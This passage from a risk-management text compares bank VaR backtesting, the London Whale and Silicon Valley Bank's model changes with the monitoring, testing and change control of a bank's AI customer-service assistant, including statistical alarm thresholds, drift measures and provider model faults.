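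The inputs are much harder to estimate than those for a loan. Banks have decades of default records, but harmful actions by agents are rare and attackers keep changing their methods. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, a bank would need about 3,000 harmless steps to show that h is below 1 in 1,000, and the result might not hold against a new attack. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and do not solve the estimation problem.

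The three factors also tend to rise together, because an attacker may make a harmful action more likely, hide it from the bank and extend its reach all at once. Suppose 3% of requests are attacks and the factors have the following values.

| | Ordinary request | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harmful action | 1% | 20% |
| Severity | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blast radius | $50 | $500 |
| Expected harm | $0.25 | $100 |

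Multiplying the factors' averages together gives an expected harm of $0.51 per request. The correct figure is 0.97 × $0.25 + 0.03 × $100 = $3.24, more than six times as much. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the correct figure was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

An average also doesn't show the risk of a fault that costs $56,000 in a day. Banks hold capital against loan losses well above the average. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent, because leaked data, lost money and broken rules have no common unit and some harms are irreversible. Their argument seems overstated for refunds, where the harm is mostly money and capital can absorb it. It is much more convincing for an agent that reveals a customer's new address to a violent former partner. Capital can't undo that harm, so the bank has to make the disclosure impossible, for example by giving the agent no access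 to addresses.

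## Monitoring a system in use

After release, the bank has to check whether a model still works as well as it did in testing. Backtesting does this for value at risk (VaR), but the team running a customer-service assistant has to rely on several incomplete sources of evidence.

### The Basel zones

An exception is a day on which the loss exceeds VaR. With a 99% VaR, a bank should expect about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, roughly a year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, an international standard that national regulators adapt for their own banks, sorts results into green, amber and red zones by the number of exceptions. More exceptions mean a higher multiplier, which raises the capital the bank must hold against trading losses.

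The last three columns of the table show how likely an accurate model and two faulty ones are to fall in each zone. These figures follow from probabilities in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model (1% of days) | Faulty model (2% of days) | Faulty model (5% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
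| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 0.5% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 80.5% |

The committee decided against a single cut-off because none works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and still accept 43.9% of models that produce exceptions at twice the proper rate. A cut-off of ten would almost never reject an accurate model, but it would accept 97% of those faulty ones. In the amber zone, the bank can therefore present more information about its model, although its capital requirement normally rises. In the red zone, the supervisor can ban the model.

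The first increase in the multiplier, from 1.50 to 1.70, roughly corrects the error that five exceptions imply. Five exceptions in 250 trading days is 2%, so the bank's figure is in effect a 98% VaR. If losses follow the normal distribution, a 99% VaR is about 1.13 times as large, and 1.50 × 1.13 is about 1.70.

The standard also makes exceptions harder for a bank to ignore. A day with no VaR figure or no profit figure counts as an exception, and the bank has to explain each exception in writing. US banks count their exceptions once a quarter under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), and the count can increase the capital they must hold. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that JP Morgan had to hold billions of dollars more in capital after the second quarter of 2025, when new US tariffs unsettled markets and exceptions at US banks reached their highest number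 since 2021.

### What backtesting caught in 2007 and 2008

*VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), by the risk software company Northstar Risk, collected the exceptions that banks reported to US regulators. Some banks used a 95% VaR, which normally produces about 13 exceptions a year.

| Bank | Normal number | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | 2–3 | 2 | 9 | 25 |
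| Bank of America | 2–3 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 2–3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Morgan Stanley | 13 | 1 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 13 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Bear Stearns | 13 | 0 | 27 | Rescued in March |
| Lehman Brothers | 13 | 1 | 4 | Bankrupt in September |

UBS did even worse, with 29 exceptions in 2007 at the 99% level, when two or three would have been normal, according to Jorion's *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009). There were none in the first half of the year, 16 in the third quarter and 13 in the fourth. The 16 were UBS's first since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a Risk.net report from late 2007.

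A backtest can test a model only against conditions that have already occurred. Backtesting proved UBS's model wrong only after the losses had begun, and by then UBS could not easily sell its super senior mortgage securities.

Goldman Sachs got an earlier warning because it looked at individual trading desks. In December 2006, according to a newspaper account that Jorion cites, the firm noticed that its mortgage desk's losses had exceeded VaR for several days in a row. It investigated and reduced its exposure. The firm-wide count gave no reason for concern, since Goldman had only three exceptions that year, far fewer than normal.

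Lehman's four exceptions in 2007 were also well below normal, and it failed the next year. The number of exceptions measures the accuracy of the forecast, not the amount of risk. If a bank doubles all its positions, its VaR and its losses both double, and the count stays the same. *Exceptions to the rule*, another Risk.net article, concluded from the crisis that exceptions can't be used to predict which banks will fail.

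### Too few exceptions, then too many

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2014) used confidential daily data from five large US banks. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded VaR, and the banks' average VaR was roughly twice the loss that they actually exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7–4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% at the other two. These exceptions also came in clusters, which shouldn't happen if a model adjusts properly to each day's risk.

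Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. Most of the models had overstated risk in the quiet years and badly understated it in the crisis, but averaging the two periods made them look accurate.

The models adjusted slowly partly because they relied on long histories. The banks used about three years of market data on average, and new data typically took about a month to enter the calculation. Three of the banks took VaR directly from the worst days in that history. With 750 days, the 1% level is roughly the seventh- or eighth-worst day, so the first few very bad days of a crisis may barely change the figure. O'Brien and Szerszeń found that a model giving more weight to recent trading results had fewer exceptions during the crisis and no significant clusters. But it could not have fully replaced the banks' models, because it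 couldn't show which positions were causing the risk.

*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) reported that VaR was too high again after the crisis. Northstar's figures show the same pattern. Seven firms had 12 exceptions in 2002–2006, when an accurate model would have produced about 141, and six firms had 30 in 2009–2014, compared with about 264.

The Basel rule doesn't penalise a bank for having no exceptions, but a VaR that is too high can hide an increase in risk. If VaR is twice as high as it should be, the bank's risk can double before exceptions reach their normal rate, and the backtest will probably stay in the green zone throughout.

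### Why most wrong answers leave no record

Suppose 2% of the assistant's conversations contain an error, counting minor ones. At a million conversations a month, that is 20,000 conversations with errors. If one affected customer in ten notices and one in ten of those complains, the bank receives 200 complaints. Customers are much more likely to notice a wrong fee, which appears on their statement, than a wrong explanation of their rights. Complaints can also double because the bank added a complaint button to its app.

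For most of the assistant's answers, the bank never learns the outcome. It can use several substitutes, each of which misses something.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Staff review of a random sample | Errors that customers didn't notice | Rare errors, and those the reviewer doesn't recognise |
| Complaints | Errors that cost customers money or time | Errors that customers never discover or don't report |
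| Reversals, such as a fee decision that staff later overturn | Wrong decisions in cases that staff look at again | Wrong answers in all other cases |
| Repeat contacts within a week | Answers that didn't solve the problem | Wrong answers that the customer believed |
| Fixed test questions, run every day | Changes in the model, prompts or documents | Topics outside the test, and faults that appear only in longer conversations |

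Repeat contacts can be especially misleading, because fewer customers may come back if an assistant confidently but wrongly tells them they have no right to a refund. The measure would then improve as the answers got worse. Complaints and reversals can also arrive late, since a customer given the wrong deadline for disputing a payment may not find out for two months.

Fixed test questions give the fastest warning of a sudden change. If the assistant normally answers 196 of 200 questions correctly and one morning gets only 180 right, something in the system has probably changed, because the questions are the same. The bank has to update the correct answers whenever its fees or rules change, and send the questions through the live assistant, not a copy on a test server.

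Of these methods, only staff review of a random sample estimates the error rate across all conversations. The sample has to be random because staff who review only conversations that customers rated badly will miss every error that left the customer satisfied.

### Setting an alarm

Suppose staff review 400 random conversations a week, which takes about 20 hours at three minutes each. With a normal error rate of 2%, they should find about eight errors. They will find more in some weeks by chance, so the bank needs to decide beforehand how many should trigger an alarm. The binomial formula gives the consequences of three possible thresholds.

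| Alarm at | Weeks with a false alarm | Chance of an alarm in a week when the error rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 12 errors | 11% | 88% |
| 15 errors | 1.6% | 64% |
| 18 errors | 0.14% | 34% |

An alarm threshold of 12 would produce about six false alarms a year, and staff might learn to ignore them. A threshold of 18 would produce only about one every 14 years but would miss a doubled error rate in two weeks out of three. A threshold of 15 is a reasonable compromise, with slightly less than one false alarm a year.

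Even with this alarm, a doubled error rate would give about 7,000 extra customers a wrong answer before the alarm sounded. The assistant has about 230,000 conversations a week, so doubling the error rate adds 4,600 wrong answers a week, and the alarm would take 1.6 weeks to sound on average.

The bank can instead use two steps, much as Basel supervisors ask for more information in the amber zone. When reviewers find 12 or more errors, they review another 400 conversations from the same week, and the alarm sounds only if they find 12 or more again. The chance of a false alarm is 0.11 × 0.11, or about 1.2%, and the chance of catching a doubled error rate is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77%. Both figures are better than those for a single alarm at 15, and when the error rate is normal, the second step adds only about six extra reviews of 400 conversations a year.

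Small increases are harder to detect. If the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%, an alarm set at 15 errors goes off in only about 8% of weeks, even though the bank is giving about 5,000 more wrong answers a month. Staff should also compare longer periods, such as this quarter and the last.

An alarm for too few errors is also useful. If the true rate is 2%, reviewers will find two errors or fewer in only about 1.3% of weeks. A count that low may mean that the assistant has improved or that the reviewers have started to skim. A manager can check by having someone else grade the same conversations.

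These figures hold only if the reviewers recognise every error. If they miss a quarter of them, finding eight errors in the sample means there were about eleven. A judge model could grade far more conversations, but its mistakes would require the same correction as in testing. The bank can track changes in the error rate only if the grading stays equally strict. For example, a switch to a new judge model could look like a sudden change in the assistant.

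### When customers' questions change

Errors can also increase because customers have started asking harder questions. This is a form of drift, a change over time in a model's inputs or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. Credit risk teams often measure such changes with the population stability index, for example to check whether today's loan applicants resemble those in the development data. The index is

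sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies it to the types of question customers ask the assistant.

| Question type | Old share | New share | Contribution to the index | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | 60% | 45% | −0.15 × ln(0.75) = 0.043 | 1% |
| Cards | 30% | 30% | 0 | 1% |
| Disputed payments | 10% | 25% | 0.15 × ln(2.5) = 0.137 | 11% |

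The total is about 0.18. By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 is a moderate shift and anything higher is a large one. In this example, even a moderate shift raises the overall error rate from 2% to 3.5%, although the assistant answers each type of question exactly as well as before. The bank could reduce errors by sending more disputed payments to staff, but not by going back to an earlier version of the language model.

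The index doesn't show whether a change is good or bad. If the shares moved back from 45/30/25 to 60/30/10, the index would again be 0.18, but the error rate would fall to 2%. The index also depends on the categories, so it can miss a change within one. If customers start asking about the fees on a new card, the share of fee questions may stay at 60% even though the assistant has no document about that card.

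The bank can apply the same formula to the assistant's behaviour. Suppose the assistant used to answer 90% of customers, pass 8% to staff and refuse to help 2%, and now answers 80%, passes on 8% and refuses 12%. The index is about 0.19. That gives staff a good reason to read some of the refusals, though it doesn't prove they are wrong. The bank can calculate the index from every conversation without grading any of them.

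### Faults that Anthropic's checks missed

The provider can also change the system without the bank's knowledge. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) points out that most controls in asset management assume a model behaves consistently between reviews. In its example, a fund's trading strategy uses another company's language model, and an upgrade to that model could change the strategy's returns without setting off any alert, because no single part of the system is broken.

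Anthropic's problems in 2025 show how long such a change can go unnoticed, even by the provider. From early August to early September, three separate faults made some of its Claude models' answers worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often.

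The first fault affected a small percentage of requests to one model from 5 August and became more common from 29 August, according to a company notice quoted by the software developer Willison in *Anthropic status* (2025). Anthropic fixed it on 4 September, a month after it began. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had found the causes of all the reported problems by 12 September.

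Users noticed a decline in Claude's performance before Anthropic's tests detected it. The decline at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic said in its postmortem that its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three bugs behind the decline also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the reports didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made it harder to find examples of the problems. Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

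A bank using the affected models might not have noticed either. Suppose a fault sends 1% of requests to the wrong servers and spoils half of those replies. A daily test of 200 questions would have one extra failure on average, which would look like chance. In a million conversations a month with one reply each, the same fault would spoil about 5,000 replies.

A similar problem arose in 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes that affected the company's coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April. The changes did not affect the service that businesses use to connect their own software to Claude, so they would not have affected a bank's assistant built on that service.

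One change, made on 26 March, was meant to speed up sessions that a user resumed after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) notes that Claude then seemed forgetful and repetitive. Another change limited the length of Claude's replies, which also made them worse. According to InfoQ (2026), neither Anthropic's internal tests nor its employees' use of the product caught any of the three problems, partly because employees were using a different version from customers.

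These faults are especially relevant to a bank because it writes its own prompts and decides how much of a conversation the assistant keeps. A daily test made up of single questions could not have found the bug of 26 March, which appeared only after an hour's pause. The bank's tests should include some long conversations, with pauses like those real customers take. Staff who try out the assistant should use the same version as customers. In both years users' complaints were right when the company's tests looked normal, so the bank should investigate a rise in complaints even if its test results haven't changed.

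### Serious failures that an average hides

Under the OCC's examiner framework, according to Morrison Foerster, monitoring may cover "low-frequency events that could cause material harm" as well as average performance. Random sampling is a poor way to find such events. Suppose the assistant handles a million conversations a month and reveals another customer's balance in one of every 50,000. That is 240 leaks a year. Staff who review 400 randomly chosen conversations a week will read about 20,800 in a year and have a 34% chance of seeing even one of the leaks.

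Software can check every reply for this kind of failure by comparing any account details in the reply with those of the logged-in customer. If it catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags one reply in 10,000, it will flag about 118 conversations a month, assuming one reply in each. Employees can read those in about six hours and find 18 of the 20 leaks.

A wrong deadline is harder for software to recognise, since a reply may give a date that is correct for a different type of card, so the bank can review extra conversations on the riskiest topics, as it did in testing. Suppose 2% of conversations concern dispute deadlines, and an outdated document makes half of those answers wrong, up from the usual 2%. About 2,300 customers a week will get a wrong deadline. The random sample of 400 will include about eight conversations on the topic, so reviewers will find about four more errors than usual,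 and an alarm set at 15 errors will sound in only about one week in five. If staff also review 50 deadline conversations each week, they will find about 25 errors in them instead of the usual one.

Reviewers should also look for clusters of errors, as O'Brien and Szerszeń did with VaR exceptions. Eight errors in a week is normal, but if six of them concern a card that the bank launched on Monday, the system has a new fault that the total doesn't show.

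For the most serious failures, a single case should trigger an alarm. The Basel requirement to explain every exception would be a sensible rule here too. If the assistant obtained another customer's balance, for example, staff would have to find out how and check whether this had happened in other conversations, even if the monthly error rate was the lowest on record.

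## Changing a model or its limits: the London Whale and Silicon Valley Bank

When a model shows risk above a bank's limit, the bank can reduce the risk, raise the limit or change the model. Reducing the risk usually costs money, while the other two options cost almost nothing. Those options are sometimes justified, because limits can be badly set and models go out of date, so a bank needs a way to tell a real correction from an excuse. JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 both changed how they measured a risk while they were over their limit for it.

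### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out, mostly in safe bonds. Its London traders also dealt in credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The bank called this portfolio a hedge against losses elsewhere. Other investors nicknamed its head trader, Bruno Iksil, the London Whale because the trades were large enough to move the market.

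The fullest public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). Investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents, but four of the main participants in London refused to be interviewed.

In December 2011, senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets so that the bank would need less capital. Selling was the obvious way to do this, but the traders also had to keep costs down and stay in a position to profit if a company unexpectedly went bankrupt, according to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014). They tried to meet all these demands by buying more contracts to offset the ones they held. In three months, the portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

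Iksil's supervisor also hoped to get lower figures from the models. In an email that December, he proposed cutting risk-weighted assets by $13 billion, $7 billion of it through changes to models.

The office had a limit of $95 million on its one-day value at risk (VaR) at the 95% level. On 16 January 2012, the portfolio pushed the office over that limit and the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. The bankwide breach lasted four days, and notices went to the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and other senior managers.

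The office's risk staff wrote that a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%. On 23 January, Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer raised the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time they expected the new model to be ready. Nobody ordered the traders to sell. Dimon's whole reply to the request was "I approve", and he later said he could normally make such a decision in seconds.

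The bank's model reviewers approved the new model on 30 January, and the bank applied it to the figures for 27 January. The office's VaR for that day fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions were the same.

### A hurried approval

The bank had a reasonable case for a new model. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but Patrick Hagan, the mathematician who built the new model, told the subcommittee that this had not happened once in the previous year. The old model therefore seemed to overstate the risk. Later in 2012, after the losses had become public, the bank introduced another model, which also lowered VaR.

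The way the bank made the change is much harder to defend. Hagan worked with the traders, had never designed a VaR model before and felt heavy pressure from his supervisor to finish quickly. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), the reviewers this time relied on the office itself for the parallel testing and did little backtesting because the office lacked the data.

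The reviewers noticed that the model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand, which made mistakes likely. They asked the office to automate this, but approved the model before it had done so, and nobody checked afterwards. Hagan ran the model himself and often spent hours a day entering data. He didn't discover until April or May that the results were wrong.

The bank also considered cutting the office's limit from $95 million to $70 million when it introduced the model, but didn't. Ina Drew, who ran the office, explained that "everything can't happen at once".

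Even a $70 million limit would have allowed more risk than the $95 million limit did under the old model. If the new model gives half the old figure for the same positions, a $95 million limit allows as much risk as $190 million did before, and a $70 million limit allows as much as $140 million did. The bank would have had to lower the limit to $47.5 million to keep it equally strict. If the old model overstated risk, the bank might have had good reason to allow more, but somebody should have made that decision openly.

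### The error in the spreadsheet

One mistake affected the model's estimate of volatility, or how much the market typically moves. Hagan intended the spreadsheet to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new values. It divided by their sum instead, as Forensic Legibility's *Case 088* describes. If the rate rises from 100 to 110, the two calculations give

intended: 10 / 105 = 9.5%

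actual: 10 / 210 = 4.8%.

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every change. The error was hard to spot because the estimates still rose and fell on the right days.

In a simple VaR model, halving the volatility halves VaR. If returns are normally distributed, losses then exceed a 95% VaR on about 51 days a year instead of 12 or 13, so a proper backtest would probably have exposed the fault. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) points out that such errors are common because people mistype formulas and add new mistakes when they change each other's files.

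The error explains only part of the fall in VaR. JPMorgan Chase found that a correctly built version would also have given a lower figure than the old model, but did not say how much lower. Hagan said the new model's results were generally about 20% below the old model's, and was surprised to hear of a 50% drop. With a 20% drop, the office's VaR on 27 January would have been about $106 million, still over its limit.

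### What the model hid and what people ignored

VaR was one of five measures with limits or warning levels. The office broke them more than 330 times from January to April 2012, presumably counting many of the same breaches again each day they continued.

| Measure | What it estimates | Breach | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | Daily loss exceeded on 5% of days | From 16 January | A higher limit, then a new model |
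| Small rise in credit spreads (the cost of insuring debt) | Loss if spreads rise by 0.01 percentage points | From 6 January, and more than 1,000% over by mid-April | Staff asked for a higher limit and planned a new measure |
| Larger rise in credit spreads | Loss if spreads rise by a tenth | From 22 March | Drew stopped trading the next day but kept the positions |
| Stress tests | Loss in an imagined crisis | From 29 March | The breach continued for a month |
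| Stop-loss | Actual losses over 1, 5 or 20 days | Five-day level from 26 March | No serious investigation |

Staff fairly objected that the measure of small rises in spreads assumed all spreads rise by the same amount, when those of riskier companies usually rise more. But the bank's investment banking arm already used a version that corrected for this. The Chief Investment Office produced one for senior managers in April and could presumably have done so in January.

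In its five-day stop-loss calculation, the bank left out any day whose loss had already broken the one-day level, because it didn't want to penalise the same loss twice. Both levels were $70 million. Suppose the portfolio lost $20 million, $80 million, $20 million, $20 million and $90 million on five successive days. The total is $230 million, more than three times the five-day level, but the bank would have counted only $60 million and recorded no five-day breach.

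The clearest warning was an estimate of how much the portfolio could lose in a year of severe stress, which rose from about $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February. When the office's head of market risk saw the new figure in early March, he told a colleague that it looked like "garbage". He later said he meant that it was unreliable. The bank's head of model development attributed the $3 billion increase since January to a charge of roughly 10% on $33 billion of positions the office had added, but the office's staff disputed his model.

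The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. This matched the warning partly by luck, since the warning was an estimate for a very bad year, not a forecast. But if managers had taken it seriously in early March, they could have prevented the largest trades later that month.

The new VaR model removed the limit that had most troubled senior managers. Iksil wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR had kept him from buying as much as he wanted. On 6 April, the new model gave a VaR of $68 million for the office, while the old one would have given $192 million. The OCC told the subcommittee that without the model's hurried approval, the traders would have had to reduce their risk.

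That is plausible but not certain. Managers had already raised the VaR limit once, and for months they let the office exceed its limit on exposure to small rises in credit spreads. They could have raised the VaR limit again or tolerated a breach of it. The model change explains why the VaR warnings stopped, but people also ignored warnings from other measures.

The change also misled outsiders. In April the bank reported a first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office, only $3 million more than in the previous quarter, without mentioning the new model. On 10 May it restored the old model, raised the first-quarter figure to $129 million and disclosed a $2 billion loss. The bank later paid regulators about $1.02 billion in penalties, according to Zeissler and colleagues.

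### Silicon Valley Bank's patient depositors

Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption in its measure of interest-rate risk. The bank held deposits from technology companies and had invested much of that money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Banks measure this risk by estimating how much a rise in rates would reduce the economic value of their equity, which is the value of what they own minus the value of what they owe.

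The effect of a rise in interest rates on a bank depends heavily on how long customers leave their deposits. Money that stays for years at low interest is like a cheap long-term loan to the bank. When rates rise, that loan becomes more valuable to the bank, which offsets some of the loss on its bonds.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of four years, so they lose roughly 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. The bank's limit on losses from a two-point rise is 25% of its equity.

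| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits owed | Loss of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $8 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion, or 44% |
| 3.5 years | $8 billion | $6.3 billion | $1.7 billion, or 17% |
| None, because customers withdraw at once | $8 billion | $0 | $8 billion, or 80% |

By assuming that its customers are more patient, the bank ends its breach without selling a single bond.

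The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure found that the bank had exceeded its interest-rate risk limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis, the bank lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, which brought its measured risk back within the limit. The review found the new assumption poorly supported. Deposits had roughly tripled in two years, so there was little history to base it on, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates are rising.

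Interest rates rose by more than four percentage points in a year. By the end of 2022, the bonds that Silicon Valley Bank intended to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value on its books, a gap nearly as large as the bank's total equity. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The new assumption didn't cause the losses, since the bank had already bought most of the bonds, and a better measure of interest-rate risk wouldn't have predicted such a fast run. But rates had only just begun to rise in April 2022, and the breach gave managers a good reason to sell some bonds or buy protection while that was still fairly cheap. The consultant's study also shows that an outside opinion offers little protection if nobody with authority questions it.

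### Rules for changing a measure

Anyone should be able to propose a change to a model, including the people whose results the change would improve, because they often know the model's faults best. But those people shouldn't also build, test and run the new version, as Hagan and his colleagues largely did. Banks tend to produce lower estimates of risk when they gain from low estimates, so reviewers have good reason to scrutinize a proposal from a unit that is over its limit.

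The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate any model that substantially lowers reported risk. A bank could do this internally by having a more senior reviewer examine any change that moves a risk figure by more than 10%. The rule should also cover increases. If only reductions faced extra scrutiny, models would gradually come to overstate risk so much that they could not show a real increase.

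The bank should then run the old and new models side by side and explain the difference. Reviewers can do this by making one change at a time. Suppose the old model gives $132 million, a new method lowers this to $110 million, and more recent data lower it to $100 million. If the finished model gives $66 million, $34 million remains unexplained, and reviewers who look for the cause may well find a faulty formula.

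The old model should stay in force while a unit is over its limit, unless someone outside the unit, with no share in its profits, agrees in writing to the change. The main objection is that the old model may be wrong, in which case the bank would sell good investments needlessly. A sensible compromise is to let the unit keep its positions but not add to them until reviewers finish checking the new model. Reported losses on JPMorgan Chase's portfolio had reached only about $100 million by the end of January 2012, so a freeze at that point could have prevented most of the damage.

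If the reviewers approve the new model, the bank should reset the limit on the same day. It should also report both models' results for several months, so that nobody mistakes a change of method for a change in risk.

### Deciding what a breach will trigger

People at JPMorgan Chase told the subcommittee that their limits were prompts for discussion, not "hard stops". But when limits were breached, most of the discussion was about whether to raise the limit or replace the measure, and little was about the trades that had caused the breach.

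After the losses, the bank gave the Chief Investment Office 260 limits. It also required staff to tell the chief executive and other senior managers about any breach that exceeded a limit by more than 30% or lasted at least three days. A committee of the board asked for regular reports on model approvals and on how managers respond to serious breaches, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013).

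The subcommittee doubted that more limits and reports would help, because the office had ignored the five measures it already had and Dimon knew about the January breaches. It preferred a rule requiring whoever receives an alert to investigate it, and requiring the unit to cut its position within a few days without being given a higher limit.

That rule is better, though it can be expensive. The portfolio's largest net position, $82 billion in one index of company debt, equalled 10 to 15 days of all trading in that index, so selling it quickly would have driven the price down. A good first response to most breaches is therefore to stop adding to the position, which costs little and leaves time to find the cause. A limit on the size of a single position would have stopped the problem earlier, but the office had none.

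A bank can write similar responses for its customer-service assistant. Suppose reviewers' weekly sample shows twice the normal number of errors. The supervisor on duty could have to take these steps:

1. On the same day, stop all changes to the assistant except repairs.
2. Within two days, find the topics with the extra errors and send those questions to staff.
3. If the error rate is still too high after a week, restore the last version that passed a full test.
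4. If that doesn't work, switch the assistant off and use the fallback.

The supervisor shouldn't need the project team's permission for any of these steps. Someone outside the team could grant an exception, with a written reason and an end date. The team should have to ask someone more senior to extend it, because otherwise a temporary limit can easily become permanent.

### Which changes to an assistant need a full test?

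A bank may change a VaR model once a year, but the team behind a language model may change something every few days. Four changes a week is about 200 a year. If people grade 3,000 conversations for each change and spend three minutes on each conversation, they need 30,000 hours a year, or about 16 full-time employees. Grading the answers to a fixed set of 200 questions would take about 2,000 hours a year, roughly one employee's work, and software can check some of the answers.

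The bank therefore has to match the test to the change.

| Change | Test before release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A different language model or a new version from the provider | Full test, including hostile questions | Any answer could change |
| A new tool, a higher refund cap or a new group of customers | Full test and a new ranking | Mistakes could do more harm |
| New rules in the prompt about what the assistant may promise or refuse | Full test | A rule for one topic can affect others |
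| An updated fee schedule | Fixed test set, plus new questions about the changed fees | Most errors will concern one topic |
| Different wording for an existing instruction | Fixed test set, plus several versions of the affected questions | Small differences in wording can change answers |
| A new judge model | Both judges grade the same old replies | The measure has changed, not the assistant |

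A fixed test set catches only fairly large faults. Suppose the assistant gives a seriously wrong answer in 0.3% of conversations, and each of 20 small changes adds 0.05 percentage points. A 200-question test would not detect any one of these increases, but together they raise the rate to 1.3%. At a million conversations a month, that is 13,000 seriously wrong answers instead of 3,000. The team should therefore compare each new version with the last one that passed a full test, not just with last week's, and repeat the full test every few months even if every change was small.

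Urgent repairs are an exception. If the assistant is quoting last year's overdraft fee, the bank should correct the document immediately and run the test set afterwards. The team should record each urgent repair, because a team that makes three a week is probably avoiding the tests.

### Running two versions side by side

When both versions answer the same questions, the bank can learn more from the questions on which only one fails than from the totals. Suppose the current version fails on 10 of 1,000 questions and the new one on 26, and they fail together on 6. The current version then fails alone on 4 questions and the new one on 20. If the versions were equally good, each of these 24 cases would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance that the new version would do worse in at least 20 of them is

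[C(24, 20) + C(24, 21) + C(24, 22) + C(24, 23) + C(24, 24)] / 2²⁴ ≈ 0.08%.

The new version is almost certainly worse on questions like these. If it had failed only 8 questions that the current version passed, and the current version had still failed 4 that the new one passed, the bank would need more questions to decide. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would do at least that badly about 19% of the time.

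The bank can also send copies of real customers' questions to the new version while customers see only the current version's replies. It has to disconnect the new version's tools first, or both versions may refund the same fee. This method works best for the first message of a conversation, because later messages respond to the current version's replies and may not make sense after the new version's.

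Longer conversations therefore need a gradual release. If the bank gives the new version to 1% of customers, it will handle about 10,000 conversations in a month. A fault that spoils 2% of those conversations will affect 200 customers, compared with 20,000 in a full release.

### When the provider changes the model

The bank should follow the same procedure when a provider gives notice that it will retire a model. It finds every use of the model in its inventory and, in the first few days, runs the fixed test set for each use on the replacement. The bank then learns which uses will need new prompts while there is still time to write them, and can fully test the uses that could do the most harm.

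The notice period may be too short for all this, so the bank can test the provider's new versions as they come out instead of waiting for notice that the old one will be retired. This costs more, and some of the tested versions will never reach customers, but the bank will usually have a replacement ready.

The team should save the model version, prompts, documents and tool settings as one release, because prompts adjusted for a new model may work badly if the team has to return to the old one. The team can return only while the provider still offers the old version, so the bank should switch well before that version's retirement date.

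The bank should also avoid changing its prompts in the same week as the model. If both change on Monday and wrong answers double on Tuesday, the team can't easily tell which change to reverse. When the daily test results fall and the bank has changed nothing, the provider's systems are a likely cause. The team should hold back its changes until it has found the problem.

### A pass mark rewritten after a failed test

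Suppose the bank allows no more than eight severe failures in 3,000 test conversations. The current version had four, but the provider's new version had 14. The project team argues that six of the 14 were minor failures. In each, the assistant gave the wrong deadline for disputing a payment but also told the customer to check the card agreement. Under the team's definition, the new version had eight severe failures and passes.

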